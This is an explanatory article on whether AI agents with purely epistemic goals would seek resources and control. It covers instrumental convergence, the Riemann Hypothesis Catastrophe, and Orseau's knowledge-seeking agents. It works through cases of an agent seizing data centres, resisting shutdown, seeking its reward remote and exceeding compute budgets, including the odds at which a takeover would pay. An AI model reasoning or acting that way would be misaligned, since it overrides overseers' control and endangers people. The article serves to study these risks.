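# Knowledge-seeking AI agents and whether they would gather resources and control

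## What it means for an agent to want only knowledge

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Usually the goal is a state of the world, such as a won game or a cured disease. A smaller group of agents, some real and some hypothetical, have epistemic goals, which concern only what the agent itself knows. Such an agent may try to answer one question or to learn as much as it can about its surroundings. Saying that it "wants" knowledge means that its choices maximize some measure of what it knows, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

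An agent with an epistemic goal may still have reason to acquire matter, money and power over others, even though its goal includes none of them. Learning can require libraries, computers and telescopes, which all require resources. Whether the agent has such a reason depends largely on the kind of knowledge it wants and the obstacles to getting it.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

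A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as most people want a train ticket only to get somewhere. Harmless-sounding final goals raise concern because of the instrumental goals they may lead to. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless final goal may still behave harmfully unless its designers take great care. Omohundro described several "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems would have, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

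Omohundro's standard example, which he works through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that cares only about winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If somebody rewrote its goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the rewrite. It needs computers to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of an earlier talk, Omohundro claimed more generally that an agent with almost any goal does better with more space, time, free energy and matter.

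He later reduced the argument to a conditional in *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016): if your goal is good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is plausible for chess. For an agent that wants only to know something, one has to check whether more resources would help, and which ones.

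*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and best-known wording. The thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom proposes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and resources. Two of his examples involve goals that are close to epistemic. One AI's only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and the other's is to calculate decimals of pi. He argues that the pi calculator would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself.

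He also argues that an agent may keep gathering resources after its goal looks finished. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it keeps checking. It does so because it still has doubts, and an agent whose whole goal is to know an answer can have the same sort of doubts.

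Bostrom qualifies this argument more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gather them or to turn them into something useful. Rivals also complicate the argument in ways he says nobody fully understands yet.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the thesis's inference that many agents will pursue power because power would help with many goals. He argues that the claim about what agents will do is much harder to establish than the claim about what would help with their goals. Money would help with plenty of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that showing an agent tends to seek power does not establish how much it would seek, and that the step from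 wanting some power to disempowering humanity needs its own argument.

The first half of this objection applies less well to an agent that wants *only* knowledge. Thorstad's other goals hold him back, but a pure knowledge seeker has no other goals by definition. If resources would help such an idealized agent, it is therefore much more likely to pursue them, though not certain to, since gathering them may hinder its search for knowledge more than having them helps. The objection still applies to real systems, because it is doubtful that any of them has only one goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but warns that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. This is a reason to examine epistemic goals one by one.

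### Four epistemic goals

Knowledge appears in the general argument as a means to other goals. In the usual models, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. This value is never negative, and it is zero for a fact that will never change a decision. As Bostrom notes, these models assume that knowledge has no final value. That assumption fails for an epistemic agent, which values knowledge for its own sake. It may use resources to learn a fact about a dead galaxy even if the fact will never affect any of its decisions.

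"Wanting knowledge" can mean at least four different goals, which people easily confuse. An agent may want to answer one question, and perhaps to be certain that the answer is right. It may want surprising observations, meaning ones it had thought improbable, whether or not it learns anything from them. A stricter goal is to gain information about the world, which requires observations that change the agent's mind about what kind of world it is in. Finally, an agent may want to predict its observations accurately, which it can do by understanding the world better or, more easily, by staying somewhere predictable.

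The four agents respond differently to a fair coin that they already know to be fair. The surprise seeker can watch the tosses forever, because it can never predict them. The information seeker gains nothing, since each toss leaves its beliefs about how the world works unchanged. The predictor would much prefer a two-headed coin, because it could predict every toss. The agent with the question ignores the coin unless its question is about coins.

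### How much an observation teaches

The difference between surprise and information is exact, and it takes a little probability theory to state it. Suppose the agent keeps a list of hypotheses. Each one is a candidate account of how the world (the "environment", in the technical literature) answers the agent's actions with observations. The agent gives each hypothesis h a weight w(h), and the weights add up to 1. Its weights before an observation are its prior. When observation e arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by P(e | h), the probability that h gave to e, and rescales so that the weights again add up to 1:

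w(h | e) = w(h) · P(e | h) / P(e), where P(e) = Σ w(h) · P(e | h)

This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are the posterior.

Two quantities then do most of the work. Entropy is the average unpredictability of something, in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. One can take the entropy of the next observation, and equally the entropy of the agent's weights, which says how unsure it is among its hypotheses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior says how far an observation has moved those weights:

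KL = Σ w(h | e) · log₂ [ w(h | e) / w(h) ]

It is zero if nothing has moved, and it is never negative. This is the information gain of the observation.

An agent choosing between experiments doesn't yet know what it will see, so it has to average the information gain over the possible results, weighting each by its probability P(e). This average, the expected information gain, equals the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, which is the amount of uncertainty the agent expects the experiment to remove. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built such a measure on Claude Shannon's work and applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Lindley was writing about the design of experiments, but the phrase also describes an epistemic goal rather well. Other measures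 are possible, and Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, saw no universal agreement on what qualifies as a valid one.

If two hypotheses, A and B, are equally likely at the start, the agent's uncertainty is 1 bit. A test that always tells A from B removes all of that uncertainty, so the expected gain is 1 bit. If the test is right only 90% of the time, either result leaves the agent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.469 bits. The expected gain is then 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

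Before the test, the two possible readings were equally likely, so either one carried 1 bit of surprise. Of that bit, 0.531 was information about A and B, and the missing 0.469 came from the test's random error. An agent that seeks surprise would value the whole bit, while one that seeks information would value only the 0.531. The information seeker would gain nothing from a test that was right half the time, even though that test's readings would be just as hard to predict.

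A second reading from the 90% test, with independent errors, adds only about 0.211 bits on average. If the first reading favoured A and the second favours B, the agent returns to even odds and is less certain than before, but the KL divergence of that step is 0.737 bits because its weights have moved a long way. Information gain and loss of uncertainty are therefore equal on average but can differ for a single observation. However often the agent repeats the test, it cannot expect to gain more in total than the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with.

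Most formal work on knowledge-seeking agents starts from AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, roughly every world that a computer program could simulate. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, gives each environment a prior weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler worlds start with more weight. AIXI predicts with the weighted mixture of all these environments, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. This takes unlimited computation, so a real agent built to the definition "would compute forever, never taking any action at all", as Orseau and Ring put it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an unlucky prior can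 make even the ideal version misbehave drastically. AIXI explores only as far as it expects exploring to bring reward, and according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. Knowledge-seeking agents keep AIXI's machinery but replace reward with a measure of knowledge, so their only aim is to explore.

### Empirical and logical ignorance

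The reason an agent doesn't know something matters as much as what it wants to know. It may be unsure which world it is in, which is empirical ignorance, or it may not have worked out what follows from things it already knows, which is logical ignorance. Chess is a clear example of logical ignorance. The rules contain all the information a player needs, and Aslanides points out that with infinite computing power perfect play is trivial, because the player can search the tree of possible games to the end. No amount of computing is enough for an agent in an unknown environment, because it can't deduce the facts it lacks from what it already knows. Leike draws a similar distinction between planning in a known environment, where the difficulty is limited computation, and learning an unknown one, where the agent has to observe.

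Bostrom describes one machine that wants to calculate the decimals of pi and another that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The decimals follow from the definition of pi, so the first machine can remedy its logical ignorance by computation, for which it needs processors, energy and time to run undisturbed. The second machine is empirically ignorant and has to take measurements, so it needs access to the beach, instruments and perhaps some way to stop people from carrying sand away. The two kinds of ignorance therefore give an agent reasons to acquire different things, and empirical ignorance more readily gives it a reason to interfere with its surroundings for the sake of the answer itself.

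Experiment and computation cannot remove all ignorance. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind even a superintelligence. Measurements have finite precision, and where simulation is not precise enough to replace experiments on things like weather, organisms or economies, those experiments take as long as the processes they study. Some logical problems demand impractical amounts of computation, and no computation can solve others, such as the general problem of telling whether a program will ever halt. Most real questions involve both empirical and logical ignorance. For example, understanding a laboratory result usually takes a good deal of calculation after the experiment.

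The distinction also affects what one can learn from AIXI and its relatives. An agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing from the processing power of another computer. Its weights change only when it observes something, so it gains no information from a proof it could have worked out from what it already knew. Theorems about such agents can bear on whether a knowledge seeker would want instruments, access or a longer life, but not on whether it would want more processors. Wanting more processors is the whole problem in the oldest example in this literature, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

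## A machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, into another. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every input for which the function gives zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, we would know much more about how the prime numbers are distributed.

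The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis since 2000, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, and nobody has won it. A machine told to find a proof lacks only knowledge of what follows logically from what it already knows, so it might have a use for a great many computers.

### Where the story comes from

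In the thought experiment, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI kills everybody by turning all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on it. Yudkowsky (2001) called this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to build AI with benevolent goals. In his version, the computers are made of "computronium", which the Alignment Forum's *Computronium* defines as matter arranged in the best possible way for computing.

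Yudkowsky recalled hearing a slightly different version of the story from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. Two years later Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also credited Minsky, in the second edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In their version the program takes over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The textbook's chapter *Philosophical Foundations* lists six risks of AI, ranging from lost jobs to the end of the human race.

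It is unclear whether Minsky ever wrote the story down. Yudkowsky says he "heard" it, Russell and Norvig say only that Minsky "once suggested" it, and the Alignment Forum's entry on the catastrophe says the idea "possibly originates" with him. Minsky may only have mentioned it in conversation or in a talk.

Minsky did publish a related warning in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). He wrote that it is dangerous to leave the choice of means to our servants, whether or not we program them. The more methods we allow them, the more we risk finding out too late that they misinterpreted our goals. He thought the ultimate risk would come from goal-achieving programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful, because a small accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. The essay doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis,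 and it describes machines deliberately built to increase their own power, whereas the machine in the Riemann story seeks power only because its problem is hard.

Bostrom retells the story in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of what he calls "infrastructure profusion", a failure in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and so ruins humanity's prospects. His machine's goal is to *evaluate* the hypothesis, so either a proof or a disproof would achieve it. The machine turns matter into computronium, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

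### The argument in four premises

The story is vivid enough that one can easily miss how much it assumes. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. The agent's goal counts only whether it gets the proof, and includes no cost for computation, matter or time.
2. More computation raises the agent's chance of getting the proof.
3. The agent can get more computation.
4. Nothing else the agent values counts against getting it.

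If all four are true, an agent that always does what best serves its goal has a reason to get more computation. The same reasoning applies after each acquisition, so an agent trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis could end up turning the solar system into computers. The Alignment Forum adds the sensible condition that building the computers must not use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better in another way.

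The missing cost matters most once the agent already has a proof, so it is easier to begin with what else the agent values.

### Whether the proof is all that the agent values

Yudkowsky was not very worried about the catastrophe, mainly because he doubted that anybody would build a machine that valued only the proof. If an AI looks for a proof because a person asked for one and it wants to help people, the proof is an instrumental goal. Killing the person who asked would defeat its purpose, an error Yudkowsky calls a larger version of putting your shoes on before your socks.

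An AI like that could still cause the catastrophe by mistake, for instance by failing to look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky thought a crude check would help a good deal. The AI would think hard about the consequences of any plan that affects many grams of matter. He also thought that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that designers would see plenty of small mistakes of this kind in the laboratory before a big one.

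The story makes much more sense if somebody makes the proof the AI's final goal. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", because the designer would be copying a goal into the machine without the reasons behind it. The designer wants somebody to receive the answer, and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. The machine would either lack this information or have it and not act on it. Yudkowsky also noticed that people who hope to control AI often propose subtler versions of the same mistake, in which something they want as a means becomes the machine's final goal.

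So premise 4 is true by definition for a pure epistemic agent, though it is much less plausible for a machine built to be useful. But Yudkowsky's reassurance about clever machines works only if the machine already cares about people, because intelligence helps an agent foresee that a plan will kill everyone but doesn't make the agent care.

### Whether more computation would help

A computer can look for a proof by brute force, testing every possible string of symbols, from the shortest upwards, to see whether it is a valid proof of the hypothesis. If a proof exists, this method eventually finds it. However, every extra bit of length doubles the number of strings, so even an enormous amount of hardware lets the search reach only slightly longer strings.

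Yudkowsky's glossary describes a hypothetical mechanical nanocomputer. One kilogram of it would carry out 10²¹ instructions a second and use 100 kilowatts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to run 3.8 × 10²¹ kilograms of these machines, or about a twentieth of the Moon's mass. Energy would therefore run out long before matter did, and people on Earth would lose the sunlight they need. Going from one kilogram to this Sun-powered machine multiplies the speed by roughly 2⁷². In the same time, the search could cover proofs about 72 bits longer, or about nine characters of text.

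A sensible mathematician, human or artificial, would instead try promising ideas first, and a machine that did so would get far more out of the same hardware. But it is hard to say how much it would gain from more hardware when working on the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows what a promising idea looks like. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that he has no good idea how to start. In 2024 he and Larry Guth of MIT made the biggest advance on the subject in decades by slightly tightening a long-standing bound on zeros off the line. Maynard regards even this as a workaround, and he expects any route to a proof to require lots of new mathematics. If the machine has no way of arriving at the right idea, running a thousand copies of it won't help.

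Still, if the agent loses nothing by using more computation, the argument only requires that more computation raise the chance of a proof even slightly. It would be strange if trying more ideas never helped, and the agent could also use the extra hardware to develop better methods.

An agent that doesn't mind how long its proof takes gains little from a faster computer, because a slow one with enough memory will eventually perform the same calculations. It still needs memory and energy, and above all it needs people not to switch it off. A patient agent therefore has less reason to acquire processors and more reason to protect the ones it has.

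The Riemann hypothesis may also be true but have no proof, since some true statements don't follow from the axioms that mathematicians use. A machine told to prove it would then never finish. Since the machine generally couldn't tell that no proof exists, it would always have some reason to continue.

### Whether the agent acts in the world

An ordinary theorem prover only manipulates formulas to carry out steps in a proof. None of those steps buys a processor or copies the program to another machine, and making the program better at mathematics doesn't change this. To cause a catastrophe by gathering resources, the system would also need a model of the world that includes its own hardware, actions that can affect that hardware, and a way of choosing those actions for their effect on the proof.

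The goal must also concern the world. Whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof is a mathematical fact that no action can change. Actions can change only whether somebody writes the proof down or whether the agent comes to know it. An epistemic goal qualifies because it concerns what the agent knows, but this requirement already excludes a lot of software that people might loosely describe as "trying to prove theorems".

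Today's technology meets these conditions more easily than the technology of 2001 did. An AI agent that can run code and use the internet can take at least some actions that might get it more computation. The harder the proof is, the more capable the machine that finds it will probably be. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, told Scientific American that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. If its abilities extended beyond mathematics, such a machine might well be good at acquiring computers.

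### Why a finished proof may not end the search

If the machine finds a proof, nothing that happens later can change the fact that it found one. Its goal therefore looks like the kind Yudkowsky discusses, which no later event can undo once it is met. He argues that after an agent meets such a goal, its continued existence no longer serves any purpose for it. He thought the agent would most likely do nothing, continue pursuing some leftover instrumental goal, or act at random.

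However, an agent that reasons with probabilities may never be entirely sure that it has succeeded. This is the doubt that keeps Bostrom's paperclip maker counting its 32 paperclips. A proof can contain an error, the program that checked it can have a bug, and the formal statement may not quite be the Riemann hypothesis. Say the agent is 99.9999% sure of its proof and could reach 99.99999% with one more check. The gain in probability is

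0.9999999 − 0.999999 = 0.0000009

If nothing in its objective penalizes continuing, the agent will continue for any gain, however small. If stopping has a value of 0.999999 and continuing has a value of 0.9999999, the agent continues. It can then gain another 0.00000009 by continuing again.

It is worth being careful about where the gain comes from, because a check on its own can't be expected to make the agent more confident. Suppose that a checker never rejects a correct proof and that it catches nine fatal errors out of ten. If it accepts the proof, the agent's confidence rises to 99.99999%. In the rare case that it finds an error, confidence in that proof falls to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these results average out at exactly 99.9999%, where the agent started. The 0.0000009 is the chance that the checker finds an error, and the agent gains it only if it can then repair the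 proof. (An agent that wants certainty for its own sake gains something even without a repair, because the check reduces its uncertainty on average.)

The checks also have to be independent. Adding checkers that share a flaw stops helping once that flaw is the only remaining source of doubt, and the agent then needs a checker of a different design. Some doubts, such as whether the axioms of mathematics contradict each other, may not shrink much however many computers the agent has, and doubts that resources can't reduce give it no reason to gather them.

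Nor does one more check require a takeover. It requires one more computer for a while, or the same computer for longer. Seizing computers is risky if people may fight back, and how much that risk matters depends on the exact wording of the goal. Suppose the agent wants to *have* a correct proof, now and in the future, and would lose everything if it lost the fight. If q is its chance of losing, seizing the computers beats stopping only when

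(1 − q) × 0.9999999 > 0.999999

so q has to be below about 0.0000009. The agent would have to be almost certain of winning.

Now suppose the agent only wants to have *found* a correct proof at some point. Losing the fight then takes away nothing it already has, since the proof is as likely to be correct as before. This goal gives the agent no reason to survive after it succeeds and little reason to be careful. But it would still do better to check the proof quietly on its own computer if that brought the same gain without a fight.

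An agent that hasn't found a proof yet has a much stronger motive to seize resources than one that has a proof and slightly doubts it. Suppose its chance of success is 1% with its present hardware and would be 50% with much more. Seizing the hardware is worth it even if the agent expects to lose the fight 97 times in 100, because its overall chance of success would still rise to 1.5% (0.03 × 0.5). Residual doubt about a finished proof might keep an agent working forever, but it is a weak motive for a dangerous gamble unless the agent is already so powerful that nobody can resist it.

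### What a cost changes

The obvious repair is to make the agent pay for computation. Let its utility be

U = P(it has a correct proof) − c × (units of computation used)

where c is the price of one unit. Suppose that each check uses one unit, that c is 0.000001, and that each check, with any repair it leads to, cuts the doubt to a tenth. An agent that starts out 99.9% sure gains 0.0009 from its first check, 0.00009 from the next and 0.000009 from the one after that. All of these are worth more than they cost. A fourth check would gain 0.0000009 and cost 0.000001, so the agent stops at 99.9999%, which is exactly where the agent without a cost term carried on.

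The penalty on resource use also limits the search for the proof. A proof is worth at most 1 to this agent, and it can always do nothing and incur no penalty, so it will never choose a plan that it expects to use more than 1/c units, or a million in this example. This limit holds however hard the problem turns out to be.

But the bound depends on the size of the penalty for each instruction. Even a penalty of 10⁻⁵⁰ would allow 10⁵⁰ instructions, or about ten months on the Sun-powered machine. If the penalty is too high, the agent never starts. Since nobody knows how much computation a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take, a designer has little basis for judging which penalties would be safe and which would let the agent succeed.

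The penalty also deters only the behaviour it covers. If it covers only the computation that the agent carries out itself, the agent may prefer to get somebody else to do the checking, and it can still use matter, money and threats without penalty. A penalty that reliably prevented the catastrophe would have to cover the harms that people care about. A designer who managed to specify those harms would have gone a long way towards giving the machine other values, and premise 4 would then no longer hold either.

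### What a stopping threshold changes

A designer could instead give the agent a utility of 1 if it becomes at least 99.9% sure of a proof, and 0 otherwise. Any certainty beyond 99.9% adds no utility, so the agent has no reason to keep checking. This works as long as the agent knows how sure it is. If it can doubt its own memory or arithmetic, it may want to verify that it really reached 99.9%, and the problem of residual doubt returns.

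The bigger difficulty is that a threshold doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. Suppose the agent could work for a year on the computers its designers gave it and end up 99.95% sure, or take over every data centre on Earth and end up 99.99999% sure. Both plans meet the threshold, so the agent is indifferent between them, and its choice may depend on something as trivial as which plan it thinks of first. If it starts with the surest plan, it will find that the takeover is good enough and stop searching. Bostrom raises this worry in *Superintelligence* about agents that aim only for a satisfactory outcome.

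When the problem is unsolved, asking the agent for less than the maximum can still require a takeover, because a modest plan may not meet the target. Suppose the designer tells the agent to accept any plan with at least a 90% chance of producing a proof. If running the available computers for a year has a 1% chance, and only an enormous expansion reaches 90%, the agent will reject the modest plan and accept the expansion.

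Combining the two repairs works better. The agent could look for the plan with the lowest penalty that meets the threshold, and give up if even that plan's penalty exceeds a fixed limit. This rules out a takeover, provided that the penalty covers what is bad about one. Most of the protection comes from letting the agent give up, and an agent that would rather fail than exceed the limit no longer cares only about the proof.

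### Mathematical AI and its budgets

AI systems now do original mathematics, and people usually decide in advance how much computation the systems may use. When Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, ran AI on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in September 2026, it set a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published manuscripts from an AI model that include a result on the zeros of the zeta function, but the Riemann hypothesis remains open.

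In the closest real counterpart to the thought experiment, Anthropic staff told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Claude soon gave up and turned to a related question, what share of the zeros can be proved to have a real part of ½. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Along the way, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate Claude agents.

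Maynard said that the related problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude's result seems to provide one. This is some evidence that computation can produce new ideas as well as routine checks, which supports the premise that more hardware would help. But he sees no path from these methods to the hypothesis itself. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small share of them could still lie off the line.

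Claude's response to its instructions doesn't fit the thought experiment well. A machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have had no reason to settle for an easier question, except as a step towards the proof. Claude seems to have treated the instruction roughly as a colleague might, as a request to do something worthwhile in that area. Its human supervisors mostly offered encouragement, such as telling it to "keep going", which suggests that its persistence came partly from them. Scientific American doesn't report any attempt by Claude to get more computers, but an article about number theory probably wouldn't mention one.

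A fixed budget makes premise 3 false for as long as the budget holds, because the agent can't get more computation. It doesn't affect the other premises. A limit that people impose is different from a penalty in the agent's own goal for using resources, but the two can be hard to tell apart from the agent's behaviour. For example, suppose one agent would use the whole solar system if it could, and another has a goal that penalizes waste. If each gets $300 to work on a hard problem, both will probably spend the money and stop when it runs out.

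The two agents should behave differently if they finish early or find a way to raise their own limits. With half the money left, the agent without a cost term would keep checking its proof, while the other might return the money. If both could bypass the limit, only the agent without a cost term would always have a reason to try, provided that more computation still helped and the attempt didn't endanger the proof. A run that stops at its limit is therefore little evidence of what the agent would have done without one, and some research agents have exceeded theirs.

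## Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents and their attraction to noise

The machine in the Riemann story is short of computation. Laurent Orseau, then an AI researcher at AgroParisTech in Paris, studied the opposite case, an agent that has unlimited computation, like AIXI, but doesn't know what kind of world it is in. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced this knowledge-seeking agent (KSA) and placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which predicts observations from a similar weighted list of computable hypotheses but doesn't choose actions.

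### Why Orseau removed the reward

Someone has to decide what AIXI is rewarded for. Orseau calls this person a "teacher" and argues that an agent with a teacher isn't fully autonomous. In the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), he adds that a definition of general intelligence that relies on a teacher is arguably incomplete. A knowledge seeker needs no teacher because it can work out from its own hypotheses how much it has learned.

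Orseau stresses that knowledge-seeking agents would be autonomous, which affects control in two ways. *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013) summarises a talk in which Orseau described an intelligent robot that people reward and punish by remote control. Such a robot should try by all means to get hold of the remote. A knowledge seeker has no reward to seize, so it lacks this particular motive for taking control, but its designers also can't steer it by rewarding good behaviour.

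Orseau's other complaint was that AIXI can stop exploring too early. Suppose a reward-seeking agent earns 0.5 per step where it is. It thinks there is a 5% chance that a room ten steps away contains a source paying 1 per step, and it looks 100 steps ahead. Staying earns 50. If it goes and finds the source, it earns 90, and if it finds nothing and walks back, it earns 40. On average, going earns

0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 40 = 42.5

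so the agent stays. It faces the same calculation at the next step and stays again. It never sees anything that could change its mind, and if the source is really there, the agent goes on earning half of what it could.

Looking 1,000 steps ahead would solve this example, because going would then earn 515 on average and staying would earn 500. But looking further ahead doesn't solve the general problem. Aslanides presents a theorem, which he traces to earlier work by Orseau, about reward maximizers whose hypotheses include every computable world. For any such agent, there is a world in which it eventually falls short of the best possible behaviour by a fixed amount and never catches up. In effect, the agent decides that its current behaviour is good enough and that more exploration isn't worth the reward it would give up.

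### How the agent scores a history

Orseau's first agent is designed for deterministic worlds, in which the same actions always lead to the same observations. Each hypothesis then predicts exactly one observation at every step, so the agent can proceed as follows:

1. It starts with its prior weights.
2. It acts, observes the result and crosses out every hypothesis that predicted something else.
3. It adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that are left. This sum, written ξ(h), is also the probability that the agent originally gave to its whole history h of actions and observations.
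4. It chooses the actions that it expects to make this sum as small as possible over its horizon, meaning as far ahead as it counts results.

A small sum is good for this agent because an improbable history has ruled out a lot of hypotheses. The two versions of the agent differ in how they turn the sum into utility:

Square-KSA: u(h) = −ξ(h)

Shannon-KSA: u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines the utilities this way, as functions of the probability of the whole history. Aslanides's thesis applies the same two functions to the probability of the latest observation alone. Both definitions lead to the same choice when the agent is choosing a single next step, because it can no longer change the earlier part of its history.

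Suppose there are four hypotheses, A, B, C and D, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the agent can press one of two buttons. For the left button, A predicts a green light and the others predict red. For the right button, D predicts red and the others predict green.

With the left button, half of the weight survives whichever light comes on. With the right button, there is a 7/8 chance that 7/8 of the weight survives and a 1/8 chance that 1/8 does. The probability of each result equals the weight that survives it, so averaging means squaring:

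left: (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5

right: (7/8)² + (1/8)² ≈ 0.78

This is where Square-KSA gets its name. It prefers the left button because −0.5 is greater than −0.78. Shannon-KSA's average is the Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for the left button and about 0.54 bits for the right one, so Shannon-KSA also prefers the left button.

In a deterministic world, an agent that looks for improbable observations is also looking for information. An observation with a probability of 1/2 eliminates half of the weight and doubles the weight of every surviving hypothesis. The KL divergence from prior to posterior is then 1 bit, which equals the surprise. The agent's total surprise is also limited. If D is true, the original weight of the surviving hypotheses can never fall below D's 1/8, so the agent's surprises over its whole life can't add up to more than 3 bits.

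### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Orseau proved that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, and Aslanides states the result for both Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA. In every world the theorem covers, the gap between the agent's expected future utility and that of the best possible policy in the same situation shrinks to zero with probability 1. The best possible policy is the one that somebody who already knew the true world would choose to eliminate the most weight for the agent.

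The theorem assumes that the world is deterministic and that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list with some weight. The proof covers only one class of horizon functions, which set how far ahead the agent looks at each age. The theorem also defines success by the agent's own utility, so it doesn't imply that the agent does anything useful for anyone else.

The earlier room example helps explain why a knowledge seeker can succeed where AIXI fails. AIXI values the room only for the reward it might contain, whereas a knowledge seeker values it because its contents are unknown, which remains true until the agent looks. It would learn nothing by staying where it is, so even a 5% doubt about the room is enough to make it go.

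However, the guarantee applies only in the long run, with no deadline. It also doesn't mean that the agent ends up knowing everything. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Nobody can refute it before then, and there are always more hypotheses of this kind. He also recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because once an agent is stuck in a trap, no policy could do better from there, so the agent meets the standard trivially. The theorem also leaves open whether the best policy involves gathering resources. If the quickest way to rule out hypotheses is to build a huge telescope, an agent that approaches the best policy will tend to build one.

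### A screen of random bits

Orseau's agents run into trouble when the world contains real randomness. Imagine a screen that shows eight random bits at every step. The agent already knows that they are random, so watching the screen teaches it nothing. There are 256 equally likely patterns, and each has a probability of 1/256. Shannon-KSA's average score is therefore log₂ 256 = 8, and Square-KSA's is −256 × (1/256)² = −1/256. Now compare the screen with a test that settles a question with two equally likely answers, and with a blank wall:

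| What the agent observes | Shannon-KSA's score | Square-KSA's score | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0 | −1 | 0 bits |
| A decisive yes-or-no test | 1 | −1/2 | 1 bit |
| Eight random bits | 8 | −1/256 | 0 bits |

Both agents prefer the screen. A test that singled out one of 256 equally likely hypotheses would score as well as the screen, but only once, whereas the screen earns that score at every step.

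Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA make this mistake because they use only the average probability of an observation, weighted over their hypotheses. That average can be low because the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true, or because the outcome is random under the hypotheses themselves. The agents therefore can't distinguish their own ignorance from noise. This does no harm in a deterministic world, where any doubt about the next observation must come from doubt about the hypotheses.

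Aslanides points out that noise can always trap these agents if it is rich enough to outweigh whatever they could gain by exploring. His example is a detuned television, and game-playing agents trained on curiosity have had a similar problem. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined a successor, KL-KSA, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). It seeks information gain, so it doesn't count noise as information.

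### The gridworld experiments

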